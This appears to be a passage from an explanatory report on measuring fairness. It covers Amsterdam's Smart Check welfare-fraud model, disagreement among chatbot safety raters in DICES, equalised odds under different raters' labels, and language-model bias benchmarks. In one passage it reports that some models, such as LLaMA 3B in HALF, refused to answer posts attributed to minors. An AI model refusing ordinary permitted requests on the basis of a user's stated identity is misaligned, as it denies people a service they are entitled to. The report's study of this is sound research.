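The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed Smart Check long before there were any pilot results. City staff presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It said that running every applicant's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also said that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and objected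 to the lack of democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables, but that answered only part of the complaint. A model that wrongly flagged the same share of every group would still process everyone's data to find a few people. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal and there was "too much emotion" in the group. The democratic complaint had some merit, since elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work.

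Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a broader case against risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration. It argues that such models have little scientific validity because governments lack reliable reference data on fraud and use unintentional mistakes as a substitute. This substitution is less misleading for Smart Check, whose stated aim was to find incorrect applications. Even so, Dutch law treats any failure to report required information as fraud, even when it is unintentional, which the city itself complained about in 2024.

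In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project. He thought it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown that the project was needed enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He told councillors afterwards that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. De Koning's team had wanted to test for about another 12 months, though he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, against a hoped-for saving of €2.4 million a year.

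Stopping the model put the caseworkers back in charge of screening. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the caseworkers' process has biases too, and that going back to it was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, did not dispute this and said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

In 2024 Groot Wassink wrote to councillors about bias among the city's staff. In the letter, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, he announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks would supply labels for people whom nobody suspected, and with enough of them the city could estimate the false positive and true positive rates for each group. But most of the people picked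 at random would have done nothing wrong, and they would have to go through the kind of needless check that Smart Check was meant to prevent.

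## Chatbot safety ratings: when groups of raters disagree

Amsterdam had no labels for most of the people its model scored. Chatbot evaluators can have many people rate each conversation, but the raters disagree. The earlier cases compared groups of people whom a system judged or affected, while this section compares groups of raters. A system that looks fair by one group's labels may look unfair by another's.

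### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations in which people tried, over at most five turns, to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. The smaller set, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 raters in the United States. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item.

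The DICES-350 researchers wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic categories. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters remained. Each answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 33% of the verdicts were unsafe, 60% safe and 6% unsure.

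Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They called 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse was true for 4%.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 36% of the White raters and 70% of the Black raters. If an evaluator drew five of the White raters at random and took a majority vote, the label would be "unsafe" about 23% of the time, compared with about 86% for five of the Black raters.

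Gaps like this can disappear in averages. When Homan and colleagues modelled all the ratings in both sets, race alone made no clear difference once they held other characteristics constant, but combinations of race and gender did. East Asian women were 54% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to answer something other than "safe". Age also had an effect, but the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for it.

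### Agreement inside and outside a group

Two groups can call the same share of conversations unsafe and still object to different ones. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, therefore measure whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. They mainly use a standard agreement score, Krippendorff's alpha:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

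Suppose pairs of raters would disagree on 50% of conversations by chance. If pairs within a group disagree on 40%, their agreement is 1 − 40/50, or 0.20. If pairs of one member and one outsider disagree on 42%, the agreement between the group and everyone else is 0.16. The group association index is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.25. An index of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference. Because agreement on safety is so low, a gap of two percentage points in disagreement is enough to raise the index from 1 to 1.25.

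The usual significance tests assume that ratings are independent, which is false when one person supplies 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead shuffle the demographic profiles (age, gender and race) among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together. They recalculate the index after each of many shuffles. If few of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, the group's pattern is unlikely to be chance. They also correct for the number of groups tested, since some would look unusual by luck.

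| DICES-350 raters | Number | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All six indices passed the basic test, but only the one for White men still passed after the correction. These men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, but there were only nine of them, which is very few for drawing conclusions about White men in general. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so averaging their ratings would suggest a shared opinion they did not have. Age groups showed no significant results. The researchers did not test combinations of age and race because some were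 tiny, with only two White millennials in the pool.

The other dataset, D3, has 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Region and age both mattered in D3. The index was 1.36 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North Americans. It reached 2.23 for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, mostly because they agreed little with everyone else (0.061). An evaluator who had concluded from DICES-350 that age was unimportant would have recruited the wrong pool of raters for D3.

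### What a majority vote discards

Suppose seven raters from group P and three from group Q judge 100 chatbot replies. All ten agree that 60 replies are safe and 20 are unsafe. The remaining 20 contain an insult that only Q's raters recognise, so the vote on each is seven to three for "safe".

The majority labels would have been the same if the evaluator had hired no one from Q. A filter that blocks only the 20 undisputed unsafe replies has a true positive rate of 100% against the majority labels, but 50% against Q's labels, which mark 40 replies unsafe.

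A balanced rater pool guarantees each group a share of the vote, but a group with a fifth of the votes can still be outvoted every time. If all 23 Black raters in DICES-350 called a conversation unsafe, 30 of the other 81 raters would have to agree for "unsafe" to have a majority.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, estimated how often this happens with generated images. They had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 images, shown with the prompts that produced them. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else and compared the average scores. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. That is about 6%, but the share would be lower in ordinary use because the researchers picked images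 on which earlier raters were split.

### Equalised odds against each group's labels

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single set of labels by running the fairness test once for each group of raters. The analysis then involves two kinds of group, the people mentioned in the replies and the people who rate the replies.

Suppose a filter screens 200 replies that mention community A and 200 that mention community B, and rater groups P and Q each label all 400. Both groups label the same 50 replies that mention A unsafe. For B, P labels 50 replies unsafe, and Q labels those 50 and another 30 unsafe. The filter blocks 2 of the additional 30.

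| Reference labels | Replies mentioning | Unsafe replies blocked | Safe replies blocked | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's raters | A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 80% | 6.7% |
| P's raters | B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 80% | 6.7% |
| Q's raters | A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 80% | 6.7% |
| Q's raters | B | 42 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 52.5% | 6.7% |

The filter satisfies equalised odds exactly under P's labels, but under Q's labels it misses nearly half of the unsafe replies about B and only a fifth of those about A. If P's raters outnumbered Q's, the majority labels would give the same result as P's, and the evaluator would report that the filter was fair.

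No adjustment can make a useful filter pass both tests. To pass under P's labels, it must block the 30 disputed replies as often as it blocks harmless ones, since P's raters count them as harmless. To pass under Q's labels, it must block them as often as it blocks unsafe ones. It can do both only if it blocks harmless and unsafe replies equally often, which would make it useless as a filter.

Rastogi and colleagues did half of this calculation on real data. They took their diverse raters' most common score as the reference and computed false negative rates for two automatic safety classifiers and for raters trained on a company-style safety policy. All three missed many of the images that the diverse raters considered biased. The policy raters and one of the classifiers did better on explicit and violent images. The paper's main comparison leaves out false positive rates, so it doesn't show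 whether catching more biased images would have meant blocking many more harmless ones.

A low true positive rate against one group's labels may also mean only that the group's raters were careless. Across all 400 replies, the filter's true positive rate is 80% by P's labels and 63% by Q's. If Q's raters had no distinctive view and simply gave the wrong label to a random 10% of replies, they would label 120 replies unsafe. The filter would block about 74 of those, or 62%, which is nearly the same as the 63% above.

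The pattern of disagreement helps to show whether Q's raters were careless or shared a view. Random mistakes would lower the rate for both A and B, but Q's raters disagreed with P's only about B. New raters from Q would give better evidence, because a shared view would lead them to pick out the same 30 replies, whereas carelessness would not.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) reports that four language models used to rate conversations agreed with the whole DICES-350 pool of human raters well enough to pass its test, but three of them failed when compared with Latinx raters alone.

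### Who calls unequal treatment unfair

Raters can also disagree about fairness itself. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of comments, often toxic, that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as Christians in one and Muslims in the other. The researchers used the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say.

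The results are odds ratios for accepting unequal treatment, with the other characteristics held constant. For example, if graduates accepted it in 30% of their answers, a ratio of 0.79 would mean that the group compared with them accepted it in about 25%.

| Raters compared | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, against younger | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
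| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school only, against a bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| No high school diploma, against a bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| White, against non-White | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |

Older raters and those with less education were more likely to call unequal deletion unfair. The paper's discussion reports the opposite age effect, but its own table contradicts the discussion. Independents objected to unequal treatment more than supporters of either party did. Race made little difference to people's own opinions, and the researchers detected no difference by gender.

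Agis Lerner and colleagues then trained language classifiers on the labels of one group at a time. They had to use raters' guesses about the average American, because raters had given personal opinions on too few pairs. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

A classifier trained on one group's labels was not always the best at predicting that group's answers. The classifier trained on non-White raters' labels scored 55.6% on non-White raters' answers, while the one trained on White raters' labels scored 58.4% on the same answers and 66.5% on White raters' answers. The choice of training labels still changed the results significantly for gender, race and age, though in no simple direction. The amount of data and the consistency of each group's answers may explain part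 of this.

The researchers also combined the classifiers so that each demographic category had one vote, and compared the result with a single classifier trained on all the labels. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White raters, so the gap between the groups grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy anyway, so equal voting may not explain the whole improvement.

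### Training on the split vote

Developers can keep minority opinions without sorting raters into groups. In the example of ten raters, a developer could train the filter on "30% unsafe" for each disputed reply instead of the majority label, "safe". Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, compared four such methods with training on majority labels.

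The researchers used two datasets. One contains social media posts, each rated for offensiveness by three people, and the groups are those the posts target. The other contains requests for legal help, which practising lawyers sorted by area of law, and the groups are the people asking, such as seniors or people on low incomes. For each group, the researchers measured how well the model's probabilities matched the split among raters, both for items involving the group and for all other items. They divided the worse result by the better one and averaged these ratios to get a fairness score, where 100% means the model did equally well for everyone. This is a looser standard than equalised odds because it combines false positives and false negatives.

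On the legal requests, all four methods improved both accuracy and fairness for two language models, and the gains were significant in six of the eight comparisons. With the best method, one model's fairness score rose from 62.3% to 72.8%. On the social media posts, accuracy usually improved, but fairness did not change significantly in seven comparisons and fell in the eighth. One reason may be that each post had only three raters, which leaves little variation to learn from.

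To test whether the minority labels caused the gain on the legal requests, Kurniawan and colleagues varied how much weight those labels carried. Fairness was lowest when the training labels were close to a majority vote, rose as minority labels counted for more, and levelled off once they had their natural weight. The researchers had also confirmed with the legal organisation that many of the lawyers' disagreements were valid, so the minority labels were not just random errors.

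The benefit depended on how the score weighted the groups. When the score emphasised the groups that the model served worst, majority voting was significantly fairer in about half of the settings on the social media posts. An evaluator concerned mainly about the worst-off group therefore has no general reason to expect this kind of training to help.

Splitting the label also doesn't give each group equal weight. If each disputed reply counts as 30% of an unsafe one, the 20 disputed replies add up to 6, and the filter that blocks only the undisputed replies has a true positive rate of 20/26, or 77%. That lies between the 100% from majority labels and the 50% from Q's labels, and it would rise if the evaluator hired fewer raters from Q and fall if the evaluator hired more.

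### Raters who use the scale differently

Some apparent disagreement comes from how raters use the rating scale. Suppose P's and Q's raters put 100 replies in the same order of severity, but Q's raters score every harmful reply one point lower on a scale from 0 to 4. P's raters give 15 replies a 4 and 15 a 3, and Q's give the same replies 3 and 2. If a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe, 30 replies are unsafe by P's labels and 15 by Q's. A filter that blocks exactly those 30 has no false positives by P's labels, but a false positive rate of 15/85, or 18%, by Q's.

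Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, designed two measures to examine this. One checks whether items are more likely to be labelled unsafe in a separate reference with each step up a group's scale. The other checks whether the group's scores separate unsafe items from safe ones at all. They applied both to the image ratings of Rastogi and colleagues.

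Whether a group seemed unreliable depended on whose judgement counted as correct. With the policy-trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others. Among East Asian raters, a rise in score from 1 to 3 did not consistently mean that an image was more likely to break the policy. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the Black groups did worst on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the policy may cover harms to historically marginalised people better than the crowd's collective view does, and they warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

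### Noise, signal or a decision

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. When raters count how often a name appears in a document, only one answer is correct. Identifying an object in a picture can leave room for honest doubt. Raters judging whether language is sexist draw on their own experience, so evaluators should expect a range of answers. Forcing agreement on such tasks can produce ratings that are consistent but meaningless. Kraus and Kroll cite a study of television violence whose strict coding rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

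Chatbot safety belongs mostly with the last kind of task, but some of the disagreement in DICES is still noise from raters who tire, misread questions or click through quickly. Removing such raters is reasonable if they are identified by their speed or by giving every conversation the same answer. Homan and colleagues describe another criterion, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, followed by a manual check. That could remove the people whose view a majority vote already discards. There is little sign of this by race in DICES-350, where the researchers dropped 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. However, they dropped 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women.

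Treating every disagreement as meaningful can also lead to harmless replies being blocked. If a company blocked any reply that at least one of 30 rater groups considered unsafe, and each group wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies by chance, it would block 79% of harmless replies. More raters per group would reduce these chance errors, but not errors that raters share, such as the misreading of dialect in the toxic-comment labels.

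Once the evaluator has dealt with carelessness and differences in scale, the remaining disagreement is what Facebook's researchers called a policy question. The company whose filter screened replies about A and B has to decide whether the 30 disputed replies are unsafe. It might defer to Q's raters if they belong to community B and recognise insults that others miss. But three in ten Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, so deferring to a group still means taking a majority within it. If the company follows Q and blocks all 30, the false positive rate for B, measured by P's labels, rises from 6.7% to 25%, and P's raters will think the filter suppresses harmless talk about B.

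## Language models that answer in free text: finding something to count

Raters in the chatbot safety studies could call each reply safe or unsafe, but most requests to a chatbot don't lead to that kind of verdict. If someone asks how to attach a résumé to an online application, the model writes 300 words of instructions, and many other replies would have worked just as well. Equalised odds can't be calculated here, because there is no decision and no correct answer to check it against. So evaluators either set tasks that have a correct answer or compare what the model writes for different groups.

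### Same post, different writer

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 datasets, covering uses from medical advice to news summaries. Its mental health tests have correct answers because annotators had labelled the posts. In the CAMS dataset, the model picks the main cause of the writer's distress from six options. In SAD, it marks which sources of stress a message mentions.

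To turn these posts into fairness tests, the researchers had a language model strip out clues about the writer. They then made 18 versions of each post, one for every combination of two genders, three ethnicities (Western, Arab and Asian) and three ages (minor, adult and senior). Only the description of the writer changes, so the reference label is the same in every version.

Every group therefore has the same base rate. By Chouldechova's identity, equal error rates then no longer conflict with equal precision, and a model that satisfies equalised odds here also satisfies predictive parity and demographic parity. Any gap larger than chance must come from the few words that state the group. The drawback is that real groups differ in more than a label. A model that misreads teenagers' slang would pass, because the "minors" in the test write the same way as the "seniors".

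Mekky and colleagues define an equalised odds gap for these tasks as the difference between the highest and lowest true positive and false positive rates across groups, but they publish no values for it. For their fairness scores, they instead measure how far the F1 score moves from its value on the post with no stated identity. They average the sizes of these changes and convert the result to a score from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer.

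| CAMS | F1, no identity stated | Change for "male" | Change for "female" | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 8B | 35.4 | +2.3 | 0.0 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 | 0.10 |

GPT-4.1 has the worst score in the table, yet it treated men and women almost identically. Its performance dropped by about two points when the writer stated any identity, including "Western". LLaMA 8B scored four times as high, although it did 2.3 points better for men than for an anonymous writer and no better for women. Equalised odds compares groups with each other, not with an anonymous writer, so it would probably have ranked these two models the other way round on gender. The score is also relative to the eight models tested, so a model's score can rise because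 another model got worse.

Some of the largest changes came from refusals. On SAD, LLaMA 3B's F1 fell by 35 points when the prompt described the writer as a minor, mostly because the model declined to answer, but by only 2 points for an adult. Mekky and colleagues treated refusals as empty answers, which lowered the score. If a model catches 80% of the positive cases it answers and refuses a random 30% of posts from minors, its true positive rate for minors is 80% if the evaluator drops the refusals and 56% if they count as misses.

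The hiring test didn't require a correct answer. The researchers counted how often adding an identity reversed the decision on a résumé, which ranged from 9% of cases for Claude 4 Sonnet to 37% for LLaMA 1B. This "flip rate" doesn't show which groups gained. Reversals in opposite directions could leave every group with the same share of acceptances, and an erratic model might reverse its decision even if the résumé stayed the same.

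To combine the datasets, Mekky and colleagues weight each one by the harm that bias could do. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health count three times as much as news summaries and general chatbots, and education, recommendations and translation count twice as much. Claude 4 Sonnet comes first with 60.7 out of 100, o4-mini second with 58.5, and GPT-4.1 fifth with 47.5. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 was second before weighting, with an average of 60.3, but its 12 published scores average 48.6, which also puts it fifth. Compared with these unweighted averages, the weighting changes little except the order of models with nearly equal scores.

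### Choosing among 56 models

A correct answer may also arrive too late to be useful. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, studied how an organisation could pick the best of several classifiers while already using them. One of their tests reuses benchmark results from 56 language models that had each judged whether 2,000 online comments were toxic, with race as the group. They value each model by

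accuracy − λ × fairness gap − cost

where the gap is the difference in the share of comments flagged in each group, as in demographic parity, and λ is the weight the organisation puts on fairness. With no difference in cost, a model with 90% accuracy and a 12-point gap beats one with 86% accuracy and a 4-point gap as long as λ is below 0.5.

For each new comment, the method uses the results so far to draw a plausible accuracy and plausible flag rates for every model, then sends the comment to the model with the highest resulting value. Models with few results have a wide range of plausible values, so they are sometimes chosen. Over 50,000 comments, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with the most accurate model alone, compared with 16.7 points lower when the models took turns. When only fairness counted, the average gap was 0.5 points above the smallest available, compared with 12.9 points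 when the models took turns. The stream repeated the same 2,000 comments about 25 times each, so a real stream would be more varied.

Kher and colleagues use demographic parity because it needs only the model's flags, which are available immediately, whereas equalised odds has to wait for the true labels. Equalised odds would also double the number of rates to estimate for the 56 models, from 112 to 224. But demographic parity has the weakness that Hardt and colleagues described. A model that flags the toxic comments in one group and harmless ones in the other can have a gap of zero, and so receive no fairness penalty whatever the value of λ.

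The method can also rank people. Kher and colleagues replaced the models with ten panels of crowdworkers, who voted on whether tweets were hate speech, and compared how often each panel flagged tweets in African American English with how often it flagged other tweets. The same trade-off between accuracy and parity applied to the panels as to the models.

### Guessing who asked from the reply

A librarian's email has no reference answer to be scored against, so Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested whether a classifier could tell the patron's demographic group from the reply. They generated emails from invented patrons whose names signalled their sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups. Some emails asked an academic library for help with research, and others asked a public library for help with tasks such as recovering an email password. Three open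 models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) each wrote 2,500 replies for each type of library.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to guess the patron's sex or race from 50 common words in the reply. If the reply doesn't depend on the patron, the guesses should be right about 50% of the time for sex and 17% for race. The best result for race was 20%, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers could detect the patron's sex only in Llama-3.1's academic replies, where they guessed correctly up to 55.8% of the time. The main clue was the greeting "Dear" followed by the patron's name, which the model used in 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men.

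This is demographic parity applied to text, since it requires the same distribution of words for every group and needs no reference answer. With equal numbers of men and women, a rule that guesses "woman" whenever the reply contains the greeting is right 50% of the time plus half the gap between the two shares. Here that is 50 + 17.7/2, or 58.9%, which is higher than the accuracy of any of the trained classifiers. A classifier that performs near chance therefore doesn't prove that the replies are the same.

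The test for race was weaker still. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, so only the surname could signal race, and many surnames are common among both Black and white Americans. A model that never detected a patron's race would produce the same result as one that detected it and ignored it.

Comparing words can't establish whether one group got worse help. Two replies could use the same vocabulary while one recommended a useful database and the other an irrelevant one. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a first screen. Earlier audits of human librarians assessed quality directly. In a 2006 study that Wang and colleagues cite, emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names received less complete and less courteous answers.

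*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does score the quality of replies. It removes identifying details from emotional-support conversations, adds a stated race, gender, age, religion or economic status, and has a language model rate each reply for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. It measures fairness by the gap between the highest and lowest group averages and by the standard deviation of those averages. Like other comparisons of average ratings, this works much like demographic parity. Chance alone produces a gap, which tends to grow with the number of groups. If chance moves each average by about 0.05 points, the expected gap is 0.06 for two groups and 0.19 for 20.

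### Image generators without human raters

In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) sent 10,226 prompts to an image generator, which made four images for each. About half the prompts were meant to provoke harmful pictures. Software scored the images for sexual, violent and hateful content and labelled the people in them as masculine or feminine presenting. The only human work was writing prompts and spot-checking 100 images to confirm that they contained no hate symbols.

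The researchers then considered a filter that blocks the 5% of images with the highest scores for sexual content and compared its effect by gender presentation.

| Prompts | Feminine images blocked | Masculine images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gender stated | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Gender stated | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Each row is a demographic parity comparison, and the direction of the gap depends on the prompts. Hao and colleagues conclude that the filter could count as fair on the last two rows, although it blocked masculine images twice as often in the matched pairs.

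The comparison also doesn't show whether the filter or the generator is at fault. Suppose the first row describes 1,000 images of each kind, so the filter blocks 48 feminine and 31 masculine ones. If all of them are explicit, the generator is sexualising women more than men and the filter is right to block them. If 17 of the 48 show women in ordinary clothes, the filter is misreading those 17. Someone has to look at the blocked images to find out, and at a sample of the others to estimate the true positive rates.

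Two of the proposed measures don't use a filter. One is entropy, which is highest when every group appears equally often. It was nearly the same for sexual prompts (0.24) and violent ones (0.25), even though the sexual images over-represented women and the violent ones over-represented men. The other measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict, on a scale from −1 to 1. Head coverings scored 0.36 with people from Arab countries and −0.11 with people from elsewhere. Software that counts headscarves can't judge whether a picture demeans anyone, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that human annotation would strengthen the measurement of stereotypes.

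### What may justify a difference

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that evaluators often adopt a metric before working out what unfairness would mean in the case at hand. They propose a definition from political philosophy, called fair equality of chances. The evaluator has to specify the harm or benefit a person receives (b), the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it (s), and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference (d). People with the same d should then have the same chances of each b, whatever their s:

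F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

The older metrics fit this formula. It is equalised odds if b is the system's decision, s the group and d the reference label. If nothing counts as decisive, d drops out and the formula becomes demographic parity. If b is the label and d is the decision, it becomes predictive parity. Choosing between the metrics therefore means choosing what may justify treating people differently.

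A man and a woman who ask a chatbot which cancer screenings they are due should get different lists. A test that changes only the stated sex and counts any difference as bias would penalise correct answers. Sex should affect which screenings are listed, but not how accurate or polite the reply is.

Truong and colleagues used the framework to examine three existing measures of stereotyping in generated text. One counts the words that distinguish a model's descriptions of Black women, for example, from its descriptions of white women. Another compares how positive the text is when only the person's identity or occupation changes. The third scores emotional tone with a word list that psychologists rated. All three treat any difference as unjustified, even though an occupation might reasonably affect the mood of a story. Their scales can't be compared, and none defines how large a gap must be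 to count as a problem. Software that measures positive sentiment may also score patronising praise favourably.

The proposal gives human raters a larger role than most benchmarks do. Truong and colleagues want annotators to reflect every population the system affects, and want those populations to help decide which harms matter and how severe they are. A 1% rate of offensive replies might be tolerable in a general assistant but unacceptable in mental health support. By this standard, HALF's harm weights shouldn't rest on the researchers' judgement alone, and Mekky and colleagues invite users to change them. Truong and colleagues' framework doesn't settle disagreements within the affected groups, which the DICES ratings showed can be wide. They claim only that it makes the assumptions explicit enough to argue about.

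### One model, opposite verdicts

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that the main obstacle is that test procedures vary too much for results to accumulate. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, producing 800 texts for each of four kinds of task. In story continuations, more than 5% of the texts about each group contained stereotype keywords, while in personnel memos the share was below 5% for every group. An auditor who used only one of these tasks could honestly report that the model had failed or that it had passed, depending on the task.

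These opposite verdicts concern how much stereotyping the model produced, not how unequally it was spread across groups. With the four tasks pooled, groups differed by at most six percentage points. A metric that compares groups would therefore have shown little difference even in the stories.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every study publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, how the researchers varied identities, the software that scored the output, and how they counted refusals. They regard refusals as a fairness outcome, since a person who gets no answer has lost access to the service. The minors in HALF are an example. Human raters would work as before, but the card would disclose their instructions and who they were. Readers could spot a flattering choice of prompts, though the card wouldn't establish which prompts an auditor should have used. The researchers say the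 standard would be less necessary if large studies found that verdicts stay the same across prompts and scoring methods.

### When the same answer is the mistake

Tests that change only the stated identity usually treat identical answers as the goal, which is wrong for questions where the accurate answer depends on identity. For example, if employers discriminate and a user asks which of two equally qualified applicants from different groups is more likely to be hired, "both have the same chance" is inaccurate.

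*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this point. Its 697 scenarios, in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, each involve two candidates with identical qualifications who differ in race, gender, class or age. The researchers ask a model who is likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should. They treat an equal verdict as the right answer to the "should" question but as a warning sign on the "likely" question. A model's score is the share of equal verdicts on "should" minus the share on "likely".

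| Equal verdicts where candidates differ in race | "Who should?" | "Who is likely?" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 gave equal verdicts even more often when asked for a prediction than when asked a "should" question. Its "should" answers alone make it look the fairest of the six models, but they give little evidence of whether it can tell the two kinds of question apart. Its score across all six areas was −0.14, compared with +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

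Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their score. It doesn't check whether a prediction is correct, and it penalises a model that declines to predict out of reasonable caution. In 255 scenarios the "should" prompt also told the model to select one candidate, so a model could give an equal verdict only by disobeying the prompt. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02.

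In the forced choices, all six models also favoured whichever candidate came first, which in the main runs was always the one from the historically privileged group. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to lean strongly towards privileged candidates. When the researchers reversed the order and averaged the two runs for hiring, its preference for the first position was 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its demographic lean was 0.11 in favour of the marginalised candidate.

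On the "should" question, the benchmark applies something like demographic parity to each pair of candidates, which is stricter than comparing group totals. A model that picked the privileged candidate in half of the pairs and the marginalised one in the rest would have equal selection rates, but it would have treated identical candidates differently in every pair. This target is open to dispute, since some theories of justice, including arguments for affirmative action, hold that a decision-maker should favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. Bhargava and colleagues leave that question open and report the direction of each model's choices separately.

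An automatic judge classified the replies, and one of the researchers checked 720 of them without seeing its labels. The judge and the researcher agreed on 98.8%, far more than the DICES raters did on safety. The researcher only had to record which candidate a reply favoured, if either. The people who wrote the benchmark had already decided which questions call for equal answers.

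## Automatic judges in place of human raters

Testing a system for equalised odds requires labels for many items in every group. Collecting them from people is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a language model as an automatic judge to rate the items instead. The judge can replace people in a fairness test only if its error rates are similar enough across groups, and checking this requires human labels.

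### How many labels a fairness gap needs

Suppose raters have found 50 violating comments by each of two groups of authors, and a filter catches about 80% of them in both groups. The 95% margin of error for the gap between the two true positive rates is

margin = 1.96 × √( TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) / n_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) / n_B )

where n is the number of violating comments labelled in each group. With 50 per group the margin is 16 percentage points either way, so a measured gap of 15 points could be chance. With 1,000 per group it is 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

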